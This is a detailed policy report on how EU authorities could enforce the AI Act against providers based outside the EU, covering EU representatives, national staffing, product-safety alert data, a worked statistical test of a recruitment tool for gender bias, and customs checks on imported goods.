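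The Commission has talked about much tougher measures. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By early December, public reports mentioned no formal proceedings, compulsory evaluations or fines against a model provider. Four months is a short time for such a case, and the Commission is preparing for long ones. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

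Staffing may slow these cases. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission estimated that it would need 53 extra full-time staff, 15 of them redeployed, for its new supervision of AI systems, and that national authorities would need 117 between them to do the same work. Both figures come from a presentation in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), in which the Commission argued for the original proposal. Lawmakers later changed the proposal's scope.

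### What centralising changes for a foreign provider

If the estimates are roughly right, one central team needs less than half the staff of 27 national ones. A provider also cannot exploit differences between authorities. These gains matter with companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which reply to letters and have European customers to lose. Both had handed over documents before the AI Office sent its formal requests about the incidents. National authorities would probably have struggled to ask questions as detailed as the AI Office's, and 27 versions of those questions would have been worse than one.

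The gain from centralising is much smaller when a provider doesn't reply. The European Union gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, with some procedural additions. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, if necessary with police help, but only at premises "located in the Union". It can order access to a system, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. A developer with no office, staff or money in the EU can ignore all of these about as easily as it can ignore a national inspector. Both the AI Office and national authorities can turn to intermediaries. Some companies received the copyright requests because they had not answered earlier enquiries, which is a small piece of evidence that centralising does not prevent silence.

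National authorities also keep many of the hard cases. Renting a model is far cheaper than training one, so most foreign companies that sell recruitment, education or credit tools in Europe will probably build on someone else's model and stay under national supervision. Some of them will be small firms with little to lose in Europe. The AI Office takes over most of the well-known companies, which are the easiest to find. It also gets some hard cases, such as an obscure chatbot whose developer also trained the model, but its small staff may deal with the large developers first.

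Supervision is not fully unified even within the Commission. The Omnibus recitals allow officials to use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. An official who learns something troubling about ChatGPT from OpenAI's risk assessment may therefore have to ask for the information again under the other law.

Centralising enforcement in the AI Office also has a political drawback. National market surveillance authorities must be independent, but the Commission told governments that this requirement does not apply to the AI Office, which has the same powers but is not formally a market surveillance authority. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also handles the tariff talks in which Washington has sought weaker digital rules. A government that wants to protect its AI companies can now press one institution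 instead of 27. The Commission is harder to intimidate than a small member state, and it has fined large American companies under other laws. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether its restraint so far comes from legal caution, a shortage of staff or concern about trade.

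## Whether someone in the EU answers for a foreign provider

Neither the AI Office nor a national inspector can enter an office in Toronto or Beijing, so both need someone inside the EU who must respond to their requests. EU law tries to ensure this by requiring foreign companies to name a contact in the EU before they sell there. Separate rules cover goods, high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models, and each set leaves out some companies.

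### What the contact must do

For goods, the main rule is Article 4 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. Since July 2021 it has applied to toys, machinery, radio equipment and other products covered by some 20 EU laws. A foreign product in these categories must have a business in the EU that is responsible for it. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2025), this can be the importer, an authorised representative with a written mandate from the manufacturer or, where there is neither, a company that stores, packs or dispatches goods for sellers. The business must check that the manufacturer's documents exist, give them to inspectors on request, and help with corrective action such as a recall. It doesn't have to test the product.

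Since December 2024, Article 16 of the General Product Safety Regulation has extended the duty to consumer products that have no EU law of their own, such as furniture. It also requires the responsible person to regularly check the product against its technical documentation.

These rules mostly do not cover AI. Article 4 applies only to products covered by a listed set of laws, and the AI Act is not on the list. The Chinese toy with a chatbot inside needs an EU contact only because toy law is listed. Whether software sold on its own counts as a product under the General Product Safety Regulation is unsettled. The AI Act therefore has two rules of its own, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

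Under Article 22, a foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate before offering a high-risk system there. The representative verifies that the declaration and technical documentation exist and that the provider has carried out the right conformity assessment. It keeps these papers and the provider's contact details available for ten years. On an authority's reasoned request, it must hand over whatever is needed to show compliance, including any logs the provider controls, and cooperate in reducing the system's risks. Authorities may contact the representative instead of the provider about any compliance matter.

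Article 54 is the equivalent for general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. It is stricter on one point, since the representative must verify that the provider has met all its obligations. For the most capable models, these include testing for systemic risks and reducing them. A small consultancy can check that a test report exists, but it could hardly check whether the tests were good.

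Unlike Article 4, both AI Act articles require a representative to end its mandate if it has reason to think the provider is breaching the Act, and to tell the authority why immediately. The authority then learns of the suspected breach but loses its contact just when it needs one, and neither article specifies who keeps the documents afterwards. For a high-risk system, the authority can at least bring a formal case under Article 83 over the missing representative.

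| Rule | Who needs a contact | Must the contact quit if the provider breaks the rules? | Fine for the contact's own failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Surveillance Regulation, Article 4 | Sellers of toys, machinery and other listed goods | No | Set by national law |
| General Product Safety Regulation, Article 16 | Sellers of other consumer products | No | Set by national law |
| AI Act, Article 22 | Foreign providers of high-risk systems | Yes | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
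| AI Act, Article 54 | Foreign providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for open-source ones | Yes | None in the Act's article on fines for models |

Under Article 22, the representative can be fined for neglecting its own tasks, but not for what the provider did. For a small or medium-sized company, the cap is the lower of the two amounts, so a representative firm with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000, however big its client.

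The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, adds another kind of liability. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim compensation from a foreign manufacturer's importer or authorised representative, which probably includes representatives under the AI Act. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help an applicant whom a recruitment tool wrongly rejected. But it gives representatives a financial reason to be careful about which providers they agree to represent.

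### Which providers need no one

The Omnibus postponed Article 22, so the Act does not require foreign providers to appoint a representative for an AI system until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Toronto company can sell its recruitment software in France for another year without a representative, and it may not need one after that if the exemption for older systems applies.

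Foreign providers of most AI systems that aren't high-risk will never need a representative in the EU. Article 50 requires providers of chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of image generators to mark the output as artificial, but it doesn't mention a representative. The bans, which are the Act's most serious rules, don't mention one either. A foreign company that breaks them by selling software for reading employees' emotions therefore has no duty to appoint a representative to whom an inspector could complain. Recital 82, as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to foreign providers' "AI systems" in general when it explains why they should appoint a representative, but the binding article covers only high-risk systems.

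A chatbot provider that trained its own model is better covered, because its Article 54 representative must cooperate with authorities on the model even when the model is part of a system. The AI Office therefore has a contact for the developer of a closed model and, in practice, for its chatbot too. A company that rents its model does not have to appoint an Article 54 representative. If it offers an AI companion app from outside the EU, the model developer's representative can explain the model but has no mandate from the app's provider.

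The other exception is for open-source models. Article 54 exempts a model if its licence lets anybody use, change and distribute it, and if its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and information on its architecture and use are public. The exemption ends if the model presents systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

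Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released the open-weight model Kimi K2 in July 2025. Newer Chinese models have overtaken it, but Moonshot published enough about K2's training to run the test. The licence allows use, modification and distribution. Its one unusual condition is that very large commercial services must display the model's name, which probably passes as ordinary attribution. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens, the fragments of text a model learns from. K2 has 32 billion active parameters and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, so:

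6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24

That is about 30 per cent of the threshold, and K2 would be exempt unless the Commission designated it because of its capabilities or reach. The estimate leaves out the later stages of training, which also count, but they would have to use more than twice the computation of the main run to put K2 over the threshold. A successor with three and a half times K2's computation would lose the exemption. Moonshot would then have two weeks to notify the Commission and would need a representative. If a developer neither notified the Commission nor published its figures, the Commission would have to make its own estimate.

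A developer below the threshold that also runs a chatbot on its open model therefore needs no representative for either the model or the chatbot. The AI Office supervises both. The developer must still publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover these duties. If it fails to do so, the AI Office can only write to it in Beijing.

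Other EU laws fill part of this gap. The General Data Protection Regulation requires most foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU to name a representative there, so the provider of a chatbot with European users normally needs one. But that representative's mandate is limited to data protection, and the representative can properly refuse to discuss anything else. The Digital Services Act also requires foreign online intermediaries to name a representative and, unlike the AI Act, lets authorities hold the representative liable for the company's breaches. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission proposed requiring non-EU companies to appoint a legal representative for consumer law as well. This would probably cover many of the consumer apps that Article 22 misses. The Parliament and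 the Council have yet to discuss the proposal.

### What a name on a label has been worth

The best evidence on how such contacts work comes from goods, and the results depend heavily on how the goods were sold. In 2022 the authorities that answered a survey for the European Commission made almost 30,000 checks on Article 4. They found no responsible business named in 7 per cent of the checks, and in another 5 per cent the named business either denied responsibility or could not be reached.

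Authorities from 11 member states got a much worse result in the second half of 2023, when they checked only online offers from outside the EU. They picked 215 offers and asked the sellers who was responsible for the product in the EU. The sellers named a business for 43 per cent of the offers, but only about a third of those businesses confirmed the role when the authorities wrote to them. In total, 31 offers, or 14 per cent, complied. The sample was small and not random, and the checks took place before marketplaces had to provide space for these details in their listings.

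That duty has improved what shoppers see. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that 68 per cent of online listings checked in 2025 gave proper details of a responsible person, and 81 per cent did on the very large platforms. In the 2026 check, 42 per cent of listings still lacked some key detail, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). But these checks looked only at what the listing displayed. The 2023 exercise tested whether there was actually someone behind each name, and two thirds of the names failed.

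EU contacts are fairly useful where they exist. Among the authorities surveyed, 72 per cent said that responsible businesses replied always or in most cases when a product looked non-compliant. Most also replied on time and cooperated. But the survey doesn't show that goods became safer. Half the authorities saw no change in compliance after Article 4 took effect, and in the product categories it covers, 12 per cent of checks found a non-compliant product in 2019 and again in 2022. The consultants who ran the survey also asked authorised representatives for their views and received no replies.

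High-risk AI will probably fall between these two results. Like the online offers, web software often reaches its user without an importer. But a company choosing recruitment software usually asks for documents and signs a contract. There are also far fewer AI providers than sellers of phone chargers, so an authority could check every representative's mandate once. The AI Act lets authorities demand a copy of the mandate, which makes this easier.

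The Act doesn't require the representative to know anything about AI, to have staff or insurance, or to limit the number of its clients, so one small firm could lawfully represent thousands of providers. EU medical-device law is much stricter. It requires a foreign manufacturer's representative to have a qualified expert at its disposal and to register in an EU database with a public section. It also makes the representative jointly liable for defective devices if the manufacturer has neglected its obligations. The European Economic and Social Committee's quality criteria would bring the rules for goods in general closer to these, and Ashton notes that the Committee also wants a public database of representatives.

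Data protection authorities have used the duty to appoint an EU representative mainly against companies that ignored it. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the website Locatefamily.com €525,000 for having no representative in the EU. The site published people's addresses and phone numbers, and those who wanted theirs removed had nobody in the EU to ask. The same year the High Court in London threw out a claim against the representative of an American company, holding that a representative can't be sued in place of the company it represents. The ruling doesn't bind EU courts, but the EU's data protection authorities had already taken much the same view in their guidelines.

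The Commission's draft European Product Act would go further for goods. As Tanti (2026) described it in September in *Online shopping shake-up*, the draft would make an importer or authorised representative in the EU legally responsible when a foreign product breaks the rules. That would make the role riskier and more expensive, and some firms that now lend their address to anybody would presumably stop. The Product Act would not change Article 22 of the AI Act unless lawmakers amended that too.

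### Importers, distributors and customers

Where a foreign provider has no useful representative, the Act still places duties on importers and distributors in the EU. An importer is a person or company that places on the EU market a system bearing a foreign company's name. It must first check the conformity assessment, the documentation, the CE marking and the appointment of a representative, and it must add its own name and address. A distributor, such as a software reseller further down the chain, must make a shorter check. If it later learns that a system it has sold doesn't comply, it must correct or withdraw the system, or make sure someone else does.

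These duties could help authorities a lot, but they apply only when someone buys foreign software to resell it. When a customer subscribes on the provider's own website, there is normally no importer or distributor between them.

Suppose that in 2028 a logistics company in Zaragoza subscribes to an American tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor built it on another firm's model, so it falls to the Spanish authorities. It has appointed no representative and doesn't answer letters. The Spanish company is a deployer, and Article 26 binds it to:

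- use the tool according to its instructions and have a competent person oversee it
- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell its workers and their representatives before using the tool on them, and tell applicants that it is using it
- watch how the tool performs, and suspend it and alert the authority if there is reason to think it presents a risk
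- cooperate with the authority

The company doesn't have to check whether the vendor has a representative. Public bodies must refuse any system that is missing from the EU database, but private employers have no such duty. The Zaragoza company could therefore easily buy from this vendor without noticing anything wrong.

An inspector can get a good deal of evidence from the employer, including the vendor's instructions, the contract, the company's own logs and the applications it received, and could compare these with the tool's rankings. If the tool keeps ranking women below men with the same experience, the logs may be enough to show it. The authority can then make the company stop using the tool and can fine it for its own breaches, up to the same maximum as a representative. Stopping its use doesn't require the vendor's help, because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling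 a system in customers' hands.

The market surveillance authority can't get the training data or technical documentation through the employer, who never had them. It also can't get the tool repaired this way, or obtain the vendor's customer list, which it would need to find the other employers.

The authority can reach more employers at once by publishing its finding. Every other employer that uses the tool then has reason to think it presents a risk, and Article 26 obliges each of them to suspend it. Some won't read the notice, and some will keep quiet. But an employer that can be fined in Spain has little reason to defend a supplier that won't answer the regulator. Losing those customers may hurt a vendor that sells mainly to businesses more than an order from the authority would.

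The employer can also become the provider if it puts its own name on the tool, modifies it substantially or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. If the Zaragoza company had set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it would be responsible for the conformity assessment, the documentation and the registration. The authority would then be dealing with a provider in Spain. The original developer would have to help by providing information and access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, as a cautious developer may well do in its terms.

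None of the duties in Article 26 applies before December 2027, and if a tool is exempt because of its age, its customers are exempt too. Workers in Spain already have some protection, because works councils have had the right since 2021 to know the rules behind algorithms that affect hiring and working conditions. The AI Act leaves such national protections in place.

Someone who uses a foreign companion chatbot for personal use is not a deployer, so if the provider does not answer an authority, the authority has no customer to turn to either.

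## Whether authorities can find the violations

An authority has to learn of a violation before it can look for whoever is responsible. Inspectors have searched for dangerous products for decades and publish some of their findings, but the search for unlawful AI systems has barely begun. The record on products gives some idea of which faults inspectors tend to catch and which they miss.

### What the alert figures measure

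National authorities sent 4,671 alerts through Safety Gate in 2025, 13 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since the system opened in 2003, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026). They also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, such as removing a product that another country had flagged, up 35 per cent. *Record number of dangerous products intercepted by the EU in 2025* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) reports that nearly three quarters of the products came from outside the EU and that 2,006 alerts, or 43 per cent, concerned goods from China.

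Inspectors therefore catch many foreign goods. The figures don't show what share they catch, because the number of alerts depends as much on the inspectors as on the goods. Italy sent 1,193 alerts, Germany 465 and France 455, while Romania sent two and Greece none. Romania has about a third of Italy's population, and its shops sell many of the same creams and chargers. The gap is too wide to be explained by differences in how dangerous the goods are, so it must come mostly from how much each country tests and reports.

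Violations that are easy to check for produce a lot of alerts. Cosmetics accounted for 36 per cent of the alerts, and almost eight in ten of those concerned BMCHA, a fragrance the EU banned because it can harm fertility. That makes roughly 1,300 alerts about a single substance, more than a quarter of the total. Cosmetics makers must print their ingredients on the packaging, so an inspector can often find BMCHA by reading the label.

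BEUC told Iraola Iribarren that the alerts showed only a small part of the problem, and that nobody could tell from them whether products had become less safe or authorities had stepped up their checks. The Commission attributes the rise in alerts to better use of the system. Stieffatre (2026), in *2025, a record year for hazard alerts on products entering EU*, also cites the growing volume of imports from platforms that don't comply with EU law. Both factors probably contributed.

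Stieffatre also calls Italy a poor performer because only 19 of its 1,193 alerts led to action by consumer protection authorities, but this may misread the figure. In the European Commission's *Safety Gate 2024* (2025), follow-up actions are those that other members of the network take after an alert, so the 19 are more likely to be Italy's own responses to alerts from other countries. If so, Italy, which sends the most alerts, seldom reports acting on those from other countries.

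The Commission has automated part of that second job. Its web crawler scanned more than 1.6 million websites in 2025 and found over 20,800 offers of products already listed in Safety Gate. The crawler is good at catching goods that come back after a ban, but only after someone has identified the danger.

Marktüberwachung Baden-Württemberg (2026), the market surveillance service of a German state, reports that it made 11,967 checks in 2025 and found defects in about 39 per cent of the products, ranging from labelling mistakes to serious dangers. Authorities tend to pick goods they already suspect, so this figure does not estimate the defect rate across the whole market. The service opened 113 fine proceedings, about one for every hundred checks, and sent 74 cases to prosecutors. Its income for the year was €501,044.

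The most useful German figures come from the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency for telecoms, energy and post, because it has also been the country's main AI authority since July. It has long checked radio equipment and the interference that electrical goods cause. According to its *Statistik Marktüberwachung 2025* (2026), it examined 2,131 types of device in German shops in 2025 and took 707 measures. Only 23 of these were sales bans, which it imposes when a company ignores a request to fix a defect. In 2024 it examined 2,464 types and took 900 measures.

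The Bundesnetzagentur's shop checks fell by 14 per cent. Over the same year its count of faulty items, which covers all its work, rose by 45 per cent, from 5.3 million (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025) to 7.7 million (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The item count presumably depends on how much stock a seller holds of each faulty product, so a few large sellers could change it by millions. A reader who saw only one of the two figures would misjudge how hard the agency had looked.

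### Who is looking for faulty AI

The AI Act requires member states to appoint market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities, which approve the independent testing organisations. On 17 June 2026, ten months after the deadline, nine member states had appointed both, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. Another twelve had made partial progress, often with a draft law. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

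Germany has since passed its law, the *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (2026), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for market surveillance wherever it doesn't name another body. The agency took over on 29 July and is also the central office for complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. That would bring the total to ten countries if nothing else has changed since June.

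Even nine may be too high a count. The institute lists Denmark as settled because a Danish law named three authorities in 2025. But on 6 August 2026, four days after the chatbot and labelling rules took effect, the newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Danes had nowhere to complain about breaches and that the country had not yet appointed a supervisor. Both accounts could be true if the 2025 law covered only the rules that applied at the time.

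The law firm CMS, by contrast, says in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that all member states have notified their authorities. Its count of about 2,000 includes those that already check the 38 categories of regulated products. By default, these bodies supervise AI in the products they check, so on paper every country has an authority responsible for AI in a toy or lift. But in countries that have appointed no new authorities, no inspector is clearly responsible for software sold on its own, such as a recruitment tool or an emotion reader.

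The 2,000 authorities also include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Each has the same powers within its own field, including access to source code, which CMS thinks most of them would find too difficult to interpret. Some of the others are better prepared because they have investigated software before. States must normally choose their data protection authority, or an equally independent one, for AI used in policing, border control and the courts, and their financial supervisor for AI in financial services.

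The European Commission's estimate of 117 full-time posts for national authorities covers only the work that it wanted to move to the AI Office, according to its *AI Omnibus* (2025). The estimate leaves out all the work that stays national, including oversight of most foreign recruitment, education and credit software. The calculation allowed at least one post for each country and ten for some. Ten countries with ten posts and 17 with one would give 117.

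The German government told the Bundestag that on 1 January 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur had 34.18 full-time posts for supervising the Digital Services Act and the AI Act together, out of nearly 1,283 in its telecommunications branch. The government would not predict the agency's budget. The industry association Bitkom expects a little over 60 extra staff for Germany's AI Act duties, which include advice and coordination as well as surveillance, and argues that these staff will cope only if they use AI heavily.

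Sixty people can do useful work, because an AI provider sells the same system in many countries and one good investigation can serve all of them. With goods, a Greek inspector may have to stop shipments of a product that an Italian inspector has already caught. But some country has to start the AI investigation, and a small one may reasonably hope that Germany or Italy will. The Act allows joint investigations, coordinated by the AI Office, into categories of high-risk system that present a serious risk in at least two member states. The Commission already funds similar cooperation on goods, in which authorities choose products together and share the testing.

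### How an authority learns of a fault

Complaints are the cheapest way for authorities to find violations, but for AI they are probably the weakest where the harm is greatest. A parent notices when an eye comes off a teddy bear, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program placed her 90th out of 100. From December 2027, employers must tell applicants that they use such a tool, and a rejected applicant will be able to ask what part it played. Blinn (2026) asked the Bundestag to make clear that the AI authorities also enforce this right to an explanation, and to require a complaints system that is easy to find and lets people describe a problem precisely.

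Complaints may work better when they come from organisations. A trade union can compare the experiences of hundreds of applicants, and a vendor that has paid for its own conformity assessment has a strong incentive to report a rival that hasn't.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident, including a breach of fundamental rights, within 15 days in most cases. An employer or hospital that discovers a serious incident and can't reach the provider has to make the report itself, which helps when a provider ignores the Act.

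The EU database of high-risk systems also relies on providers to register, but an inspector can use it to find unregistered systems. Vendors of recruitment software advertise, so an official could search for tools on sale in Spanish and look up each one. A tool missing from the database is either exempt from the high-risk rules because of its age or in breach of them. Failure to register is a formal breach that an inspector can establish without laboratory testing.

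Registration also helps authorities find providers that declare their own tool not to be high-risk. The Commission wanted to exempt these providers from registering, arguing that the duty to document their reasons, the risk of a fine and the possibility of complaints would deter abuse. But the provider keeps the documentation, for example in Toronto or Beijing, and lawmakers kept the registration requirement.

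The Market Surveillance Regulation also lets authorities look for violations themselves, by carrying out unannounced inspections, buying samples under a cover identity and taking the samples apart. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*, Article 74(5) of the AI Act allows them to do all of this remotely. For a web service, that means opening an account under another name and using it. But when they inspect a provider's internal systems remotely, they see only what the provider gives them access to.

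Some breaches are easy to see, like a banned fragrance listed on a product's label. An official anywhere in Europe can check in five minutes whether a chatbot tells users that they are talking to a machine. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on the transparency rules, so popular services that haven't signed are the obvious ones to check first. Companies that sell software for reading employees' emotions often say so on their websites. Authorities can make these checks without the provider's cooperation, but they have too few people to do them.

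### Testing a recruitment tool for discrimination

Discrimination is much harder to detect. Suppose that in 2028 a woman complains that the logistics company in Zaragoza rejected her because of the American tool that ranks its applicants. Under Spain's draft law, her case would go to the Spanish AI supervisory agency.

| Step | What the agency can learn | What it needs from the American vendor |
|---|---|---|
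| Search the EU database | Who the provider is and whether it registered | Nothing |
| Study the employer's records | Whether women do worse in practice | Nothing, if the employer holds the logs |
| Test the tool with matched CVs | Whether the tool treats equal applicants differently | A working account |
| Read the technical documentation | How the vendor tested for bias and what it found | The documents |
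| Examine training and test data | Where the difference may come from | Access to the data |
| Read the source code | How the vendor's own software changes the ranking | The code |

The employer's records come first. Say 240 men and 160 women applied, and the tool put 60 of the men (25 per cent) and 24 of the women (15 per cent) on the shortlist. Altogether 21 per cent got through. If men and women had the same chance, the gap between the two groups would still vary by luck, with a standard error of

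√(0.21 × 0.79 × (1/240 + 1/160)) ≈ 0.042

The actual gap of 0.10 is 2.4 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap that size less than 2% of the time. That is enough to suspect discrimination but not to prove it, because the men may have had more warehouse experience.

An agency can use matched CVs to test whether a hiring tool treats men and women differently. It writes 500 CVs and makes two copies of each, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. It then runs them all through the tool against the same job advertisement. Suppose the two copies get the same score in 200 pairs, and the man's copy scores higher in 190 of the other 300. If the name made no difference, the man's copy would score higher in about 150 of those 300, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. A count of 190 is more than four and a half standard deviations above that, so the name almost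 certainly affects the score.

The agency may have trouble getting an account, because vendors of business software often sell through a sales call and a yearly contract and may ask for a company registration. The tool may also behave differently for each customer, since employers can adjust what it looks for. Because the Zaragoza company has to cooperate with the agency, the simplest solution is to run the test through the company's account. The agency should repeat the runs, because tools built on language models can give different answers to the same question, and record the dates in case the vendor changes the model.

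So far the vendor has only supplied its normal service. The agency now has good evidence that the tool treats women worse, and the "sufficient reason" it needs to open an evaluation under Article 79. But it has not shown a breach of the AI Act's data rules. Those rules require the vendor to examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and to take measures against them, but they do not require equal results. To judge whether the vendor did that work, the agency needs the vendor's documentation.

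Article 74(12) entitles the agency to access the vendor's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. A cooperative vendor could arrange this within days. But because the vendor rents its model from another company, the agency would have to ask the AI Office what data the model was trained on.

Article 74(13) lets authorities demand source code only when the data and documentation have not been enough. CMS believes such a demand would be disproportionate in almost every case unless the provider refuses to cooperate at all. But a provider that refuses all cooperation won't hand over its code either, so the power is most useful against companies that are already cooperating.

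When a tool runs on a language model, its source code may reveal little about why it ranked candidates as it did, because the reasons lie mostly in the model's weights, which nobody can read like a program. The vendor's written instructions to the model could reveal more, for example if the vendor told it to mark down gaps in employment, which would hurt many mothers. But the Act doesn't define source code, and a vendor might argue that the term doesn't cover these instructions.

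If the vendor stays silent, the agency can still publish its results and stop the employer from using the tool, but it can't explain why the tool favors men. If the vendor later claims to have fixed the problem, the agency can run the 500 pairs again.

### Software that inspectors have already met

Product inspectors have dealt with software before, mostly in physical products. In February 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that connected to a phone by Bluetooth and answered children's questions over the internet. Anyone nearby could also connect to the doll and listen through its microphone. The agency acted under a telecommunications law that prohibits hidden listening devices, and it told parents to destroy the dolls.

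The agency that banned the doll had not found the flaw by sampling toys. A law student at Saarland University had written an opinion arguing that the doll was illegal, and the Norwegian Consumer Council had published its own tests two months before the ban. The agency didn't need the maker's help, because anybody with a doll and a phone could find the fault. AI authorities can expect to get much of their best information the same way, from researchers, journalists and consumer groups, and a small team that reads their work and repeats their tests could achieve a good deal.

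Since August 2025, the EU's radio equipment rules have also covered the cybersecurity of internet-connected devices. The Bundesnetzagentur, whose laboratories measure signals, now has to assess software as well, which should build some of the skills it needs for AI.

Medical apps are closer to the recruitment tool, because many of them are pure software. EU law treats an app as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and an app that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs a certificate from a notified body. Published inspection figures for such apps are scarce, but the rule points to a problem that AI authorities will share. Because the maker describes the app's purpose, a company that calls its app a wellness diary can stay outside the strict rules until somebody compares that description with what the app does. The vendor of a ranking tool has the same incentive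 to call it a filing aid.

The most discouraging precedent is from the car industry. European authorities approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised the official laboratory test and reduced emissions only during the test. American researchers found the excess emissions in 2014 by measuring cars on the road. The authorities had missed the software even though car makers face stricter checks before sale than most AI providers will.

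A provider could cheat on an inspection more easily with a web service than with a car. It can see which account is sending the CVs and from where, and 500 nearly identical pairs of CVs arriving in one afternoon don't look like normal recruitment. An inspector can spread the test over several weeks, vary the wording, mix the pairs with ordinary applications and compare the results with the employer's logs of real applicants. If the tool is fair to the invented women and unfair to the real ones, the inspector can report that difference as a finding.

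## What customs checks achieve and what they could do for AI

An inspector needs an account to test a recruitment tool, and needs the vendor to reply to requests to get its documents. A customs officer doesn't depend on either, because goods from outside the EU have to pass through customs before anyone can lawfully sell them there. If an officer holds a shipment, the seller has to act to get it released. This works well for the goods that officers check, but in 2025 they checked only about one item in 15,000.

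### How customs stops a product

Imported goods reach the EU market through a customs procedure called release for free circulation. Articles 25 to 28 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), set out how officers can interrupt this procedure.

Under Article 25, each member state chooses the authorities that control products at the border. In Finland this is customs, according to Finnish Customs' *Conformity of products*, as it is in most of the EU. Officers decide what to check by risk analysis, partly from information that market surveillance authorities give them about product types and companies with a bad record. Article 26 obliges them to suspend the release of a product if:

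- required documents are missing, or look false or incomplete
- the product lacks the labels or markings that EU law requires
- the CE marking is false or misleading
- the product names no contact in the EU, where the law requires one
- there is any other cause to believe that it breaks EU law or presents a serious risk

Officers can do most of these checks by looking at the box and the papers. An officer who holds goods must immediately notify the market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't ask customs within four working days to keep holding them, customs must release them once the other formalities are complete. A laboratory can seldom test a teddy bear in that time, but the authority only has to ask for the hold to continue. Under Article 27, release doesn't prove that a product complies.

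If the authority concludes that the product is dangerous or breaks the rules, it prohibits its sale, and under Article 28 customs refuses to release the product and records the reason. Customs may also destroy goods that endanger their users, at the expense of whoever declared them.

The authority can keep the bears at the border if a seller in Shenzhen ignores a request for documents, but the bears go through if the authority doesn't reply to customs. An understaffed authority will lose some cases this way, and so will a country that hasn't settled who is responsible for a type of product.

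### One item in 15,000

The European Commission published its latest report on these checks on 20 July 2026. Customs released nearly six billion items in 2025, according to *EU customs*, an account in the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Officers made 387,588 checks, suspended release in 205,888 cases and refused it in 58,391.

Just over a quarter of the suspensions ended in refusal. In the other cases, the seller may have produced a missing document, or the authority may have found nothing wrong or failed to reply within four days. The totals combine these outcomes, so they don't show how often an authority missed that deadline.

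The table combines these figures with those for earlier years from The Brussels Times' *Only 82 per million products entering EU are checked for compliance*.

| Year | Items checked per million | Items refused per million | Share of checks that ended in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 203 | 20 | 10 per cent |
| 2024 | 82 | 13 | 16 per cent |
| 2025 | 65 | 9.7 | 15 per cent |

Customs made about a quarter more checks in 2025 than the roughly 305,000 implied by the 2022 rate. Officers also seem to choose better what to open, since a larger share of their checks now ends in refusal. But the number of items quadrupled over the same period, far faster than anybody could hire inspectors.

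Items worth up to €150, mostly online orders, make up around 97 per cent of parcels but only about 2.1 per cent of the value of imports, according to the European Commission's *Goods bought online*. Their average price is under €9. In 2024 customs detected 1.2 non-compliant items per million small parcels, according to Agence Europe's *European customs overwhelmed by unprecedented influx of small, non-compliant parcels*, or about 5,500 items in 4.6 billion parcels. Customs refused about 64,000 items of all kinds that year. If the two counts are comparable, more than nine in ten refusals came from the 11 per cent of imported items that were not small parcels, and customs was about 90 times as likely to stop one of those items as a small parcel.

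That difference arises because a container comes with an importer who must answer for the goods. Refusing one container can also keep out thousands of identical products, while refusing a parcel sent to a family may keep out only one toy.

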